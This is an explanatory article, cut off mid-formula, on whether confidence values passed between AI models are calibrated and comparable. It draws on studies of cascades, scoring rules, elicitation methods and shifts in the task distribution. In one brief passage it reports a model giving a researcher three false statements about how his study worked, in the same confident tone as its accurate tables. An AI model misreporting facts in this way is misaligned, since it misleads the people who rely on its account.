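# Confidence values passed between AI models: when they are comparable and whether they need a common standard

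## Confidence values and calibration

A confidence value is a number from 0 to 1 that an AI model attaches to an answer as its probability of being correct. Software built on large language models now often splits a task among several of them, with one planning, another searching for documents, and another writing the final answer. Each model can pass on a confidence value with its answer. The model that reports the value is the sender, and the model or program that acts on it is the receiver. If the two are different models, perhaps run by different companies, the message crosses a model boundary, and the receiver usually cannot inspect the sender to see how it produced the number.

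A model's confidence values are calibrated if they match how often its answers are right, so that answers given at 0.9 are right about nine times in ten. The same value can mean different things from different models, because another model's answers at 0.9 may be right only two times in three. How much calibration matters, and whether models that exchange confidence values need a common standard for it, depends on how the receiving models use the values.

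### What a receiver uses the value for

The simplest use of a confidence value is to decide whether to rely on an answer or check it first. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies pipelines for questions that need evidence from several documents. An upstream model answers a sub-question, and a downstream model either builds on that answer or uses part of a limited search budget to verify it. Most such systems pass along only the answer and its supporting text, but Fan and colleagues trained their models to send a probability as well. The final answer also came with a probability, which could be used to choose which answers to rerun. In one pipeline, rerunning the 20% of answers with the lowest confidence raised accuracy by a small amount, 0.74 percentage points, while rerunning a random 20% lowered it by 0.17, so the gain came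 entirely from the choice of answers.

A receiver can also pass the question to a stronger, more expensive model. In this arrangement, called a cascade, a small model answers first, and a program keeps the answer if its confidence value clears a threshold. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) tested cascades at Khan Academy, an online lesson provider, on 2,100 decisions about whether a student's explanation of a maths problem met a marking criterion. Three experts had judged each case. The best cascade, a small Claude model backed by a large one, cost 76% less than the large model alone and agreed with the experts almost as well (0.802 against 0.819 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance).

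Dou, Lian and Li (2026) point out in *Conformal Cascade* that an operator who has promised users at most 5% wrong answers cannot work out which confidence threshold would keep that promise, because the confidence values are miscalibrated. The operator has to search for a new threshold on labelled data for every pair of models and every kind of question.

A receiver may need to weigh answers from several models. *MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a system in which a coordinating program adds up the confidence values behind each candidate answer and selects the answer with the largest total. With raw values, a model that reports 0.9 on everything has nearly twice the weight of a model that reports 0.5 on everything, regardless of how accurate each has been.

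### The definition of calibration

Write $c$ for the confidence value on an answer. A sender is calibrated if, for every value $p$ that it reports,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid c = p) = p.$$

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) illustrates calibration with 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. The same condition applies whether the confidence value comes from text the model writes or from its internal probabilities.

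The condition applies to groups of answers, so it doesn't identify which 20 of the 100 are wrong. It also holds only relative to a task distribution, the mix of tasks on which someone measured it, so a model can satisfy it on school arithmetic and fail it on programming. It can also fail once the answers are sorted by another fact, such as what another model reported. Calibration that still holds after sorting by another model's reports is a stronger property called cross-calibration.

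An accurate model is not necessarily well calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a small image classifier with an old design to a 110-layer network on the same images. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the small network's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

### Two models that both report 0.9

Suppose models A and B each attach 0.9 to 200 answers. A is right on 180 of them and B on 130. A receiver gains 1 point from accepting a right answer, loses 4 from accepting a wrong one, and gets nothing if it declines. When an answer has probability $p$ of being right, accepting it yields on average

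$$p \cdot 1 - (1-p) \cdot 4 = 5p - 4.$$

This is zero at $p = 0.8$, so the receiver should accept at 0.8 or above. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) uses the same arithmetic to set exams for models. If a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points and a right one earns 1, answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. A threshold of 0.8 gives the penalty of 4.

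If the receiver treats 0.9 as a probability, it expects half a point per answer, or +100 from each model. Accepting all of A's answers yields 180 − 80 = +100, but accepting all of B's yields 130 − 280 = −150. B's answers have a 65% chance of being right, which is below the threshold, so the receiver would have done better to decline them all. The receiver can't detect this from a single message. It needs a record of checked answers, but the record doesn't have to be enormous. If B really were right 90% of the time, its number of correct answers out of 200 would typically vary by about 4 through chance, and B is 50 short.

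The damage depends on how much the receiver loses from a wrong answer, as well as on B. For a receiver that loses only 1 point, the threshold is 0.5. B's answers then score 130 − 70 = +60, so accepting them is the right decision even though the 0.9 is badly off. Miscalibration hurts this receiver only when it puts the stated value on the wrong side of the threshold. A sender often does not know how much a receiver would lose from a mistake, and two receivers of the same message may lose different amounts. This is a reason to send a probability instead of a bare recommendation to accept, since each receiver can then apply its own threshold, although the threshold calculation works only if the number behaves like a probability.

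### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, one sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence value, takes the difference in each bin between the share of right answers and the average confidence, and weights each bin by the number of answers in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

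All of A's answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.9, so its ECE is 0. B's ECE is |0.65 − 0.9| = 0.25. Real models can have far larger gaps. Armstrong measured the stated confidence of 18 models on programming tasks and found that the same models had an ECE of about 0.13 on HumanEval, an older and easier test, and about 0.73 on a hard subset of BigCodeBench.

ECE has well-known weaknesses. It depends on the choice of bins, because errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin. If a model reports 0.6 on 100 answers and gets 80 right, then reports 0.8 on another 100 and gets 60 right, its ECE is 0.2 with narrow bins and 0 with a single wide one. Because ECE uses absolute differences, it also hides whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, which matters a good deal to the receiver in the example above. The most serious problem is that a model can push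 its ECE towards zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) mentions this problem among others. If B attached 0.65 to all 200 answers, its ECE would be 0. The receiver would decline everything and avoid the loss, but it would also forgo 130 right answers because it couldn't tell which they were.

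The Brier score is harder to game. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence value $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. A scores 0.09 and B scores 0.29. To see why the score rewards accurate reporting, take an answer whose true chance of being right is $q$. The expected score for reporting $c$ is

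$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $c = q$. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The second term, $q(1-q)$, does not depend on the report at all. It is large for answers that could go either way and small for near-certain ones, so a model's Brier score reflects how hard its questions were and how good its answers are, as well as how well it reports its confidence. Comparing the Brier scores of two models on different tasks therefore says little about their calibration.

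The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier proposed it at the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). His version sums over both outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. His example has ten forecasts, with rain on three of the occasions. A forecaster who gave a 30% chance of rain every time would be perfectly calibrated and would score 0.42. The forecasts in the example scored better, at 0.19, because they gave high chances of rain on most of the wet occasions and low chances on the dry ones.

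### Discrimination

The forecaster who always says 30% lacks discrimination. Discrimination is how well confidence values separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever scale they are on. Brier warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough to show that forecasts are useful.

The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counted as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means that every correct prediction ranks above every incorrect one. Only the order matters, so halving all of a model's confidence values would leave its AUROC unchanged but could ruin its calibration.

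A and B both have an AUROC of 0.5 on their 200 answers because each model reports the same confidence for every answer. Another model, C, is also right on 130 of 200 answers and also has an average confidence of 0.9, but its confidence varies. It reports 0.95 on 100 answers and gets 90 of them right, and it reports 0.85 on the other 100 and gets 40 right.

| Model | Right answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Payoff, accepting at 0.8 or above | Payoff, accepting at 0.9 or above |
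|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.5 | +100 | +100 |
| B | 130 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.5 | −150 | −150 |
| C | 130 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.77 | −150 | +50 |

B and C have the same accuracy and the same ECE, and a receiver that applies the 0.8 rule to their raw values loses 150 points on either. A receiver that knows C's record can earn 50 points by raising the threshold to 0.9, but no threshold does better than zero on B. Correcting B's values would stop the loss, but the receiver still could not use them to decide which of B's answers to keep.

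Burleigh's three small models show much the same thing with real data. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an AUROC of 0.857. GPT-5.4 nano had an AUROC of 0.757 and was underconfident. Its confidence averaged about 0.82, while it was right 88% of the time, yet its values still worked for routing with a suitable threshold. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used only three distinct values, nearly all close to 1, and had an AUROC of 0.678. No threshold let its cascade match the large model. Burleigh selected each threshold from the order of the values, so they did not have to be calibrated. However, the procedure relied on cases that experts had already marked, which a receiver does not have for a new sender.

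AUROC and the Brier score measure different things, so they can rank the same systems in opposite orders. On mathematics problems, Fan and colleagues found that an upstream model trained only to answer correctly had an AUROC of 0.836 and a Brier score of 0.251. A version trained to write out calibrated probabilities had a worse AUROC, 0.748, but a much better Brier score, 0.109. The first model would be more useful to a receiver that has to choose which answers to recheck first, while the calibrated version would probably be more useful to one that compares each value with a fixed threshold.

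Even if each model tends to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, comparing confidence between models may not show which model is right. Armstrong took pairs of models that had answered the same BigCodeBench task, one rightly and one wrongly, and counted how often the right model was the more confident one. This happened 42% of the time, counting ties as half, so a coordinator that picked the more confident model would have done worse than one that picked at random.

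### Three positions

Receivers can seldom look up how well a sender is calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They describe the review as an illustration and may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 included some calibration results.

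There are three positions on how much calibration is needed in messages between models. The first is that a receiver should not act on a confidence value unless it is calibrated. Fan and colleagues come close to this view when they call calibration "a prerequisite for effective confidence communication". The second is that senders should calibrate their values where they can, but a receiver can make good use of uncalibrated ones by other means. The third is that calibration requirements make up for shortcomings of present models and will become unnecessary as models improve.

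## How a model produces a confidence value, and why equal numbers differ

Software can obtain a confidence value from a model through four main elicitation methods. It can use the probabilities of the words in the answer, read a number that the model writes, measure the agreement among repeated answers, or apply a classifier trained on the model's internal states. These methods measure different things, so 0.9 from one sender can mean something different from 0.9 from another.

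### Elicitation methods

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and software can combine the probabilities of the tokens in an answer into one score. For an answer with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$ that follows a text $x$, a common score is the geometric mean:

$$c_{\text{token}} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right)^{1/T}.$$

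The geometric mean of three token probabilities, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, is about 0.71. Their product is 0.36, and a product keeps shrinking as answers get longer. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, use perplexity, which is the reciprocal of the geometric mean, and two other scores based on token probabilities, margin and P(True). Margin is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely predictions. P(True) is the probability the model gives to the token for "true" when asked, in a second request, whether its answer is true or false.

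The geometric mean takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the probabilities. An outside receiver can obtain the score only if the sender's provider releases those probabilities, and *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that they are often unavailable for commercial models. The score measures how likely the model is to produce one particular wording. If a model would write "Holland" half the time and "the Netherlands" the other half, each gets a low score even though the model always names the same country.

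Verbalised confidence is simpler. The prompt asks for an answer and a number, and the model writes both, using a few extra tokens. Anyone who can read the reply can read the number, so this method works between models without help from the provider. However, the number is generated text like the rest of the reply, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge that it may partly reflect how the prompt framed the request.

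To measure agreement, software sends the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how many replies match. If seven out of ten replies give the same answer, that answer gets a confidence value of 0.7. Free-text replies must first be grouped by meaning. A method called semantic entropy does this and then measures how widely the replies are spread over the groups. If $p_k$ is the share of replies in group $k$, the score is $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. This is 0 when all replies agree and can exceed 1 when they don't, so it is not a probability unless it is converted. Ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one. An outside receiver can collect the samples if it can query the sender repeatedly, but it can't calculate agreement from a single message. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time would still get a confidence value of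 1, or an entropy of 0.

The fourth method uses hidden states, the arrays of numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A developer collects answers of known correctness and trains a small classifier to estimate, from the hidden states, the probability that an answer is right. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi et al., 2025) describes a version that leaves the language model unchanged. It slightly disturbs the final hidden states behind each token of the answer and uses their stability as evidence of confidence. Most of the effort goes into labelling answers and training the classifier. For a closed model, only the provider can do this, and a receiver sees whatever value the provider decides to send. If the model's weights are public, a receiver could run the model and train a classifier itself.

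None of these methods is best for every model. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested perplexity, margin, P(True) and verbalised confidence as ways to decide whether a model's quick answer was good enough or the model should reason step by step. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, margin and perplexity beat a random choice at every budget for extra reasoning, while P(True) and verbalised confidence often did worse than random. P(True) worked best for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and no method reliably beat random for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Requiring every sender to use the same method would make the values more alike in kind, but it would force some senders to use a method that works badly for them.

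A field labelled "confidence" could hold any of these scores. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) lists confidence scores, token probabilities and the outputs of separate checking models among the signals that programs use to choose between models.

### The event the number refers to

Suppose a coding agent sends a bug fix with a confidence value of 0.9. The value could be the probability that the agent has found the cause of the bug, that the fix will pass the project's tests, or that the fix should be installed now. In 100 similar cases, the agent might find the cause 90 times, the fix might pass the tests 75 times, and installing it might be sensible only 60 times because some fixes break other software. Three calibrated agents could therefore report 0.9, 0.75 and 0.6 for the same fix because they answered different questions, and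 a receiver that picked the highest value would be picking the agent that answered the easiest one.

A long reply also makes many claims, and a single confidence value does not show which of them it covers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave him accurate tables of results along with three false statements about how his study worked, all in the same confident tone.

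Sometimes a model estimates the probability of the wrong event. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked models to give the probability expressed by phrases such as "almost certain". In one trial, GPT-OSS-20B gave "almost certain" a probability of 1 in 100, because it had estimated how often the text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing. The researchers could see the mistake only because they had also asked for an explanation.

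### One answer scored in several contexts

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested how much a token-probability score depends on how it is measured. They used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets, which gave 20 combinations with roughly 700 to 1,200 questions each. In a single prompt, they asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. They then kept the answer, the verbalised confidence and the right-or-wrong label fixed, and varied only the text before the answer when they read its token probabilities.

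They used three contexts. In the first, the prompt was the bare question followed by "Answer:". In the second, "Answer:" came at the start of the model's reply instead. The third was the original prompt, including its request for a probability, with "Guess:" at the start of the reply. The model had produced its answer in this third context.

| Score for the same answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
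| Verbalised confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token score, bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token score, "Answer:" in the reply | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token score, original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The average token score rose from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 after the original prompt. The token score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, and above accuracy in all 20 after the original prompt. The average ECE hardly changed, because it measures the size of errors regardless of their direction. AUROC rose in every combination, so the order of the answers changed as well as the scale.

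The choice of context could also change which method looked better. Verbalised confidence had a higher average AUROC than the token score read after the bare question, but a lower one than the token score read after the original prompt. With the bare question, the two methods' ECE differed by an average of 0.304 in absolute terms, and changing the context moved the difference by an average of 0.287. The better method switched in 8 of the 20 combinations under ECE and 8 under AUROC, counting only switches that the confidence intervals supported.

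Most of the effect came from the instruction in the prompt. Moving "Answer:" made little difference, but telling the model to give only a short guess, with no mention of confidence, was enough to put the token score slightly ahead on AUROC. The grading rule also mattered. Requiring an exact match with the reference answer, instead of accepting answers that contained it, lowered measured accuracy by about 11 percentage points on three of the datasets and moved the ECE difference by 0.181 when Kim and Kang used the bare question. With the original prompt, the same change moved the ECE difference by only 0.005.

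Kim and Kang compared scores within each model, but their results also matter for comparisons between models. If one model's token scores average 0.15 and another's average 0.73, the second may be no more confident, because changing the prompt produced the same difference with the models and answers held fixed. To compare two models fairly, a tester would need to use the same full prompt, answer starting position, method of combining token probabilities and grading rule for both. A receiver would also need to apply its threshold only in the context where the threshold was set. Kim and Kang found that a calibration map, a function that converts raw scores into estimated probabilities, did not carry over from one context to another.

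Using one model to score another's answers causes further problems. When Kim and Kang gave a model answers to rate, its verbalised confidence was 0.114 higher for a correct answer in the dataset's standard form than for an equally correct alternative name. It was only 0.056 higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong answer from another model. On questions the model had got wrong, it was about as confident in its own wrong answer as in the right one.

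Kim and Kang tested only open models on short answers in English, and did not test models that reason before answering. The effect also appeared in four larger models, the biggest with 72 billion parameters. The study used essentially one prompt to elicit verbalised confidence, so it does not show how much that confidence would change with a different prompt.

### Current models given the same prompt

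Models still differ a lot when given the same prompt and questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions with four options each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model returned an answer and a probability from 0 to 100, and the researchers ran the set three times.

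Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random and always reporting 25% confidence would give an average score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Flash-Lite also did worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by reporting 50% for every answer, whether or not the answers were right.

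Part of the spread in Brier scores reflects accuracy, although the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had a slightly worse score than Claude Opus 4.6. Scores also varied with a single model's settings. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort and 0.117 with the standard amount, so a message that named the sending model but not its reasoning setting would still omit relevant information.

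*Certainty robustness* (2026) used its own metric to score whether models express more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, and it also found large differences. Gemini 3 Pro scored +13,795, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about +8,000 each, and Llama 4 Scout scored −1,785, which suggests it was overconfident in its wrong answers.

Sánchez tested six newer models on 41 questions about a synthetic collection of financial documents. Each model answered every question three times and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. In the easier condition, the models had only the documents that contained the answer. The table shows his results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which he chose as the models with the most and the least separation between confidence levels.

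| Stated confidence | Fable 5: answers | Fable 5: share right | GPT-5.6 Sol: answers | GPT-5.6 Sol: share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–59 | 1 | 100% | 0 | – |
| 60–79 | 5 | 80% | 0 | – |
| 80–89 | 20 | 65% | 0 | – |
| 90–100 | 97 | 95% | 123 | 83% |

The receiver in the earlier example gains 1 point for accepting a right answer and loses 4 for accepting a wrong one. If it accepts every answer rated 90 or above, it takes 92 right and 5 wrong answers from Fable 5, for +72 points, and 102 right and 21 wrong answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, for +18. Most of this 54-point gap comes from accuracy, since Fable 5 was right 89% of the time and the receiver would have scored +58 by accepting all its answers. The other 14 points come from declining the 26 answers that Fable 5 rated below 90, which included 8 of its 13 errors.

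The study is small, and its automatic grader sometimes marked right answers wrong because of how the model wrote a date or an amount, which would make models look more overconfident than they were. A difference in confidence between two models can also mislead a receiver about which is right. In Armstrong's test, the more confident model was right less often than chance.

### Post-training and habitual values

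Some of these differences probably come from post-training, when a developer takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it to follow instructions and give replies that people prefer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite earlier evidence that training on human preferences distorts a model's internal probabilities. Kim and Kang repeated their experiment on the base versions of their five models, before post-training, and found a weaker effect of context. Under ECE, the effect was clearly different from zero in 11 of the 20 combinations, compared with 19 for the finished models. This suggests that post-training makes token scores more sensitive to the prompt, although it doesn't show which part of the training is responsible.

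Developers can also use post-training to improve calibration, as Fan and colleagues did. Their choices differ, and newer models are not reliably better. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that predictions fit stated confidence better in recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models than in their predecessors, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse in *ConfidenceBench* than Google's previous generation.

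Post-training can also change how often a model gives a confidence value. In *ConfidenceBench*, models from OpenAI and the Gemini 2.5 family refused many of the questions about the wording of books, mostly on copyright grounds. *ConfidenceBench* recorded each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. A receiver that filled in missing values this way would treat a refusal as a guess.

Many models also favor certain values. GPT-5.6 Sol's average stated confidence in Sánchez's easier condition was 98.5, and it never went below 90. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mostly reported either about 25% or something between 80% and 100%, and Burleigh had found only three distinct values from the same model on a different task. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range. If a model writes 0.9 or 0.95 for nearly everything, its 0.9 may show little more than that it has given an answer, and a receiver has no reason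 to give much weight to the difference between 0.9 and 0.95. A 0.9 from a model that often reports 0.4 or 0.6 is more likely to carry information about that particular answer.

### The task distribution

A model's confidence can be too high on one kind of task and too low on another. In *ConfidenceBench*, Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial reasoning and on the wording of books, but slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions. The better models were also underconfident on the unknowable questions, tending to report 25%, the value for a pure guess, though they were right far more often. Lowering all of Flash-Lite's values by the same amount would make them more accurate on the first two kinds of question but less accurate on the third.

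A model that is underconfident on some questions can be overconfident on harder ones. Scale AI, a data company, runs a leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, and measures calibration error from each model's own stated confidence. An online encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, reproduces the leaderboard as of February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, which was underconfident on all four kinds of question in *ConfidenceBench*, answered 34% of the exam correctly and had a calibration error of 46%, most likely from overconfidence. That was the lowest error in the main table. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest, 83%, with an accuracy of 6%.

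Calibration error and the Brier score are different measures, so it is hard to judge how much the results change from one test to the other. FutureHouse, a research organisation, also suggested that the exam's answers could be wrong for around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. Even so, the results differ enough that a receiver could not safely use a model's record on one test to interpret its confidence on the other.

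### Words such as "likely"

Senders often express confidence in words, and people disagree about what these words mean. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer et al., 2025) reports studies in which people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. Models may differ in the number they take a word to mean and, separately, in how likely their answers are to be right when they use it.

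Petridis and colleagues studied the first question with 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model to assign a number to 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", without any surrounding sentence. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, and gave almost the same numbers as people for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. Asking for an explanation made each model's answers more consistent but increased the differences between models.

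The researchers also tested how accurately models could convert a number to words and back. They gave a model a number from 0 to 100, asked it for a matching word or phrase, and then asked the same model in a separate query what number the phrase stood for. The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 27.7 for Llama 3 8B. Always answering 50 would give an expected error of 25. If a different model had read the phrase, it might have interpreted it differently, which could have added to the error.

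In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked at how often models are right when they use such words. They compiled a table of 115 expressions from earlier psychological studies, with the average probability that people attach to each. They had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 answer questions using these expressions, and used the table to convert the expressions to numbers. The resulting values separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in 7 of 8 tests. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics, answers with more confident wording were less likely to be right.

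Duan and colleagues therefore fitted a separate table for each model, choosing the numbers that best predicted which of its answers were correct. When each answer contains one expression and that expression is common, the fitted number is the share of correct answers among those that contain it. If 62 of 100 answers that a model calls "likely" are correct, "likely" means 0.62 from that model on those tasks. The fitted tables worked much better than other methods that need only one answer, and about as well as methods that need several samples.

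Two models could both interpret "likely" as 75% and still have different success rates when they use it, so agreement on what words mean would not make their messages comparable. Words are also coarser than numbers, so a sender loses some detail by converting a confidence value to a word. In the test by Petridis and colleagues, GPT-5.4's phrases mapped to only nine distinct numbers over 150 trials.

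## What calibration makes comparable and what it does not

If two models are calibrated, meaning that their confidence values match how often their answers are right, a receiver can treat 0.9 from one like 0.9 from the other. However, models calibrated on one task may not be calibrated on others. Calibration also only covers decisions about one answer at a time, so a receiver choosing between two models' answers needs a stronger property.

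### One threshold for several senders

In the earlier example, where a wrong answer lost four times as many points as a right one earned, a receiver that accepted raw values of 0.8 or above gained points on model A but lost points on B and C. Suppose someone corrects the values to match each model's record. A's values all stay at 0.9, B's all become 0.65, and C's change from 0.95 to 0.9 and from 0.85 to 0.4. With the same 0.8 threshold, the receiver now earns 100 points on A, declines every answer from B, and earns 50 points on C. No other threshold would do better on any of the three, and the receiver doesn't need to know which model sent which answer.

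The same rule works for any calibrated sender. Among its answers with a confidence value of $t$ or higher, the share of right answers equals the average confidence value, which cannot be below $t$:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid c \ge t) = E[c \mid c \ge t] \ge t.$$

Answers from calibrated models stay calibrated when they are pooled. If each of ten models is right on 85% of the answers it gives at 0.85, then 85% of the pooled answers at 0.85 are right, whatever share each model contributes. A receiver with different stakes only has to change its threshold and needs no new data about the senders. If it lost 19 points for a wrong answer instead of 4, it would accept answers at 0.95 or above.

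The threshold sets a minimum accuracy, so senders that meet it can still differ a lot in accuracy. A calibrated sender whose accepted values are all about 0.82 will be wrong far more often than one whose accepted values are all about 0.99. To be comparable, the senders' values must also refer to the same event, since calibration does not make probabilities of different events interchangeable.

*Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) tests the threshold rule on several language models. The researchers fitted a correction for each model's confidence using about 300 answers known to be right or wrong, then tried it on about 1,000 new questions. For most models and benchmarks, accepting only answers with a corrected confidence above $q$ kept the error rate below $1-q$.

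The alternative is to leave the raw scores uncorrected and set many thresholds. *RouteNLP* (2026) describes a routing system that sets one for each combination of task and model tier, using 500 labelled examples for each. The system accepted inadequate answers 4.2% of the time, against a target of 5%, although with samples of that size the true rate could be as high as 6.6%. Both approaches need labelled answers for every model, but corrected values can serve receivers with different error targets. A threshold is set for one target, so a receiver with a different target has to use the labelled examples again to set its own.

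Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) claim in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* that calibrated confidence values are comparable across models. They fitted corrections on half of a dataset and checked them on the other half. The ECE of an image classifier fell from 0.262 to 0.030. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answering MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, it fell only from 0.183 to 0.090. An average gap of 9 percentage points between confidence and accuracy could still put many values on the wrong side of a receiver's threshold. Because both halves came from the same dataset, the result also doesn't show that the values would stay comparable on other tasks.

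### Dependence on the method and the tasks

Calibration depends on the elicitation method and the task distribution as well as the model. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compared eight ways of assigning confidence scores to answers from one small model, Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.07 to 0.30 depending on the method.

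Calibration can also fail when the mix of tasks changes, even if the model and the method stay the same. Suppose a sender reports 0.8 on 100 answers, 50 to easy tasks and 50 to hard ones. It gets 48 of the easy tasks and 32 of the hard ones right, or 80 in total, so it is calibrated on this mix. Then the operator moves the easy tasks to a cheaper model and sends this one only the hard tasks. The sender still reports 0.8, but it is now right 64% of the time. A receiver that accepts answers at 0.8 used to break even and now loses 80 points per 100 answers.

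In a cascade, a small model answers the questions it is confident about and passes the rest to a larger model. If the larger model was calibrated on the full mix of questions, its confidence values may be too high on the ones it receives.

Bayes' rule gives an idea of the size of the error. Let $\pi$ be the sender's accuracy on the old tasks and $\pi'$ its accuracy on the new ones. Assume that right answers get the same spread of confidence values as before, and that wrong answers do too. Answers that were right with frequency $p$ on the old tasks are then right with frequency $p'$ on the new ones, where

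$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

If accuracy falls from 81% to 65%, answers at a calibrated 0.8 will be right only about 64% of the time.

Those two accuracies come from an experiment by Alves and Vermeersch, who trained a classifier to predict from Gemma's hidden states whether Gemma's answers were right. Nearly all the training questions came from SQuAD, a reading test in which the answer appears in a given passage. They then applied the classifier unchanged to six other question sets, on which Gemma was right less often. With the threshold still at 0.5, the share of accepted answers that were right fell from 95% to 88%.

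When applied to all answers above the threshold together, the formula predicts that the lower accuracy alone would cause a fall to about 89%. Lower accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier also accepted fewer of the right answers, 63% instead of 76%. Alves and Vermeersch say that their data do not separate the two effects. The classifier was also underconfident from the start, so the experiment shows that a threshold did not carry over to harder questions, which is slightly different from showing that calibrated values became uncalibrated. To get back to 95% accuracy, the receiver could accept only 20.7% of the new answers, even with a threshold chosen on those answers, compared with 62.1% on the original questions.

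Language is part of the task distribution too. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that Llama 3's confidence was calibrated only in English, while Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in every language tested, including English. Earlier studies reviewed in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) found larger calibration errors in languages that have little training data or differ greatly from English. A receiver that handles requests in Swahili therefore learns little from a sender's good calibration record in English.

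### Calibrated values that do not tell answers apart

Once corrected to report 0.65 every time, model B is calibrated but still lacks discrimination. A formula known as Murphy's decomposition separates these two properties within the Brier score. Sort the $N$ answers by confidence value, so that $n_k$ answers have the value $p_k$ and a share $o_k$ of them are right, and let $\bar{o}$ be the overall accuracy. Then

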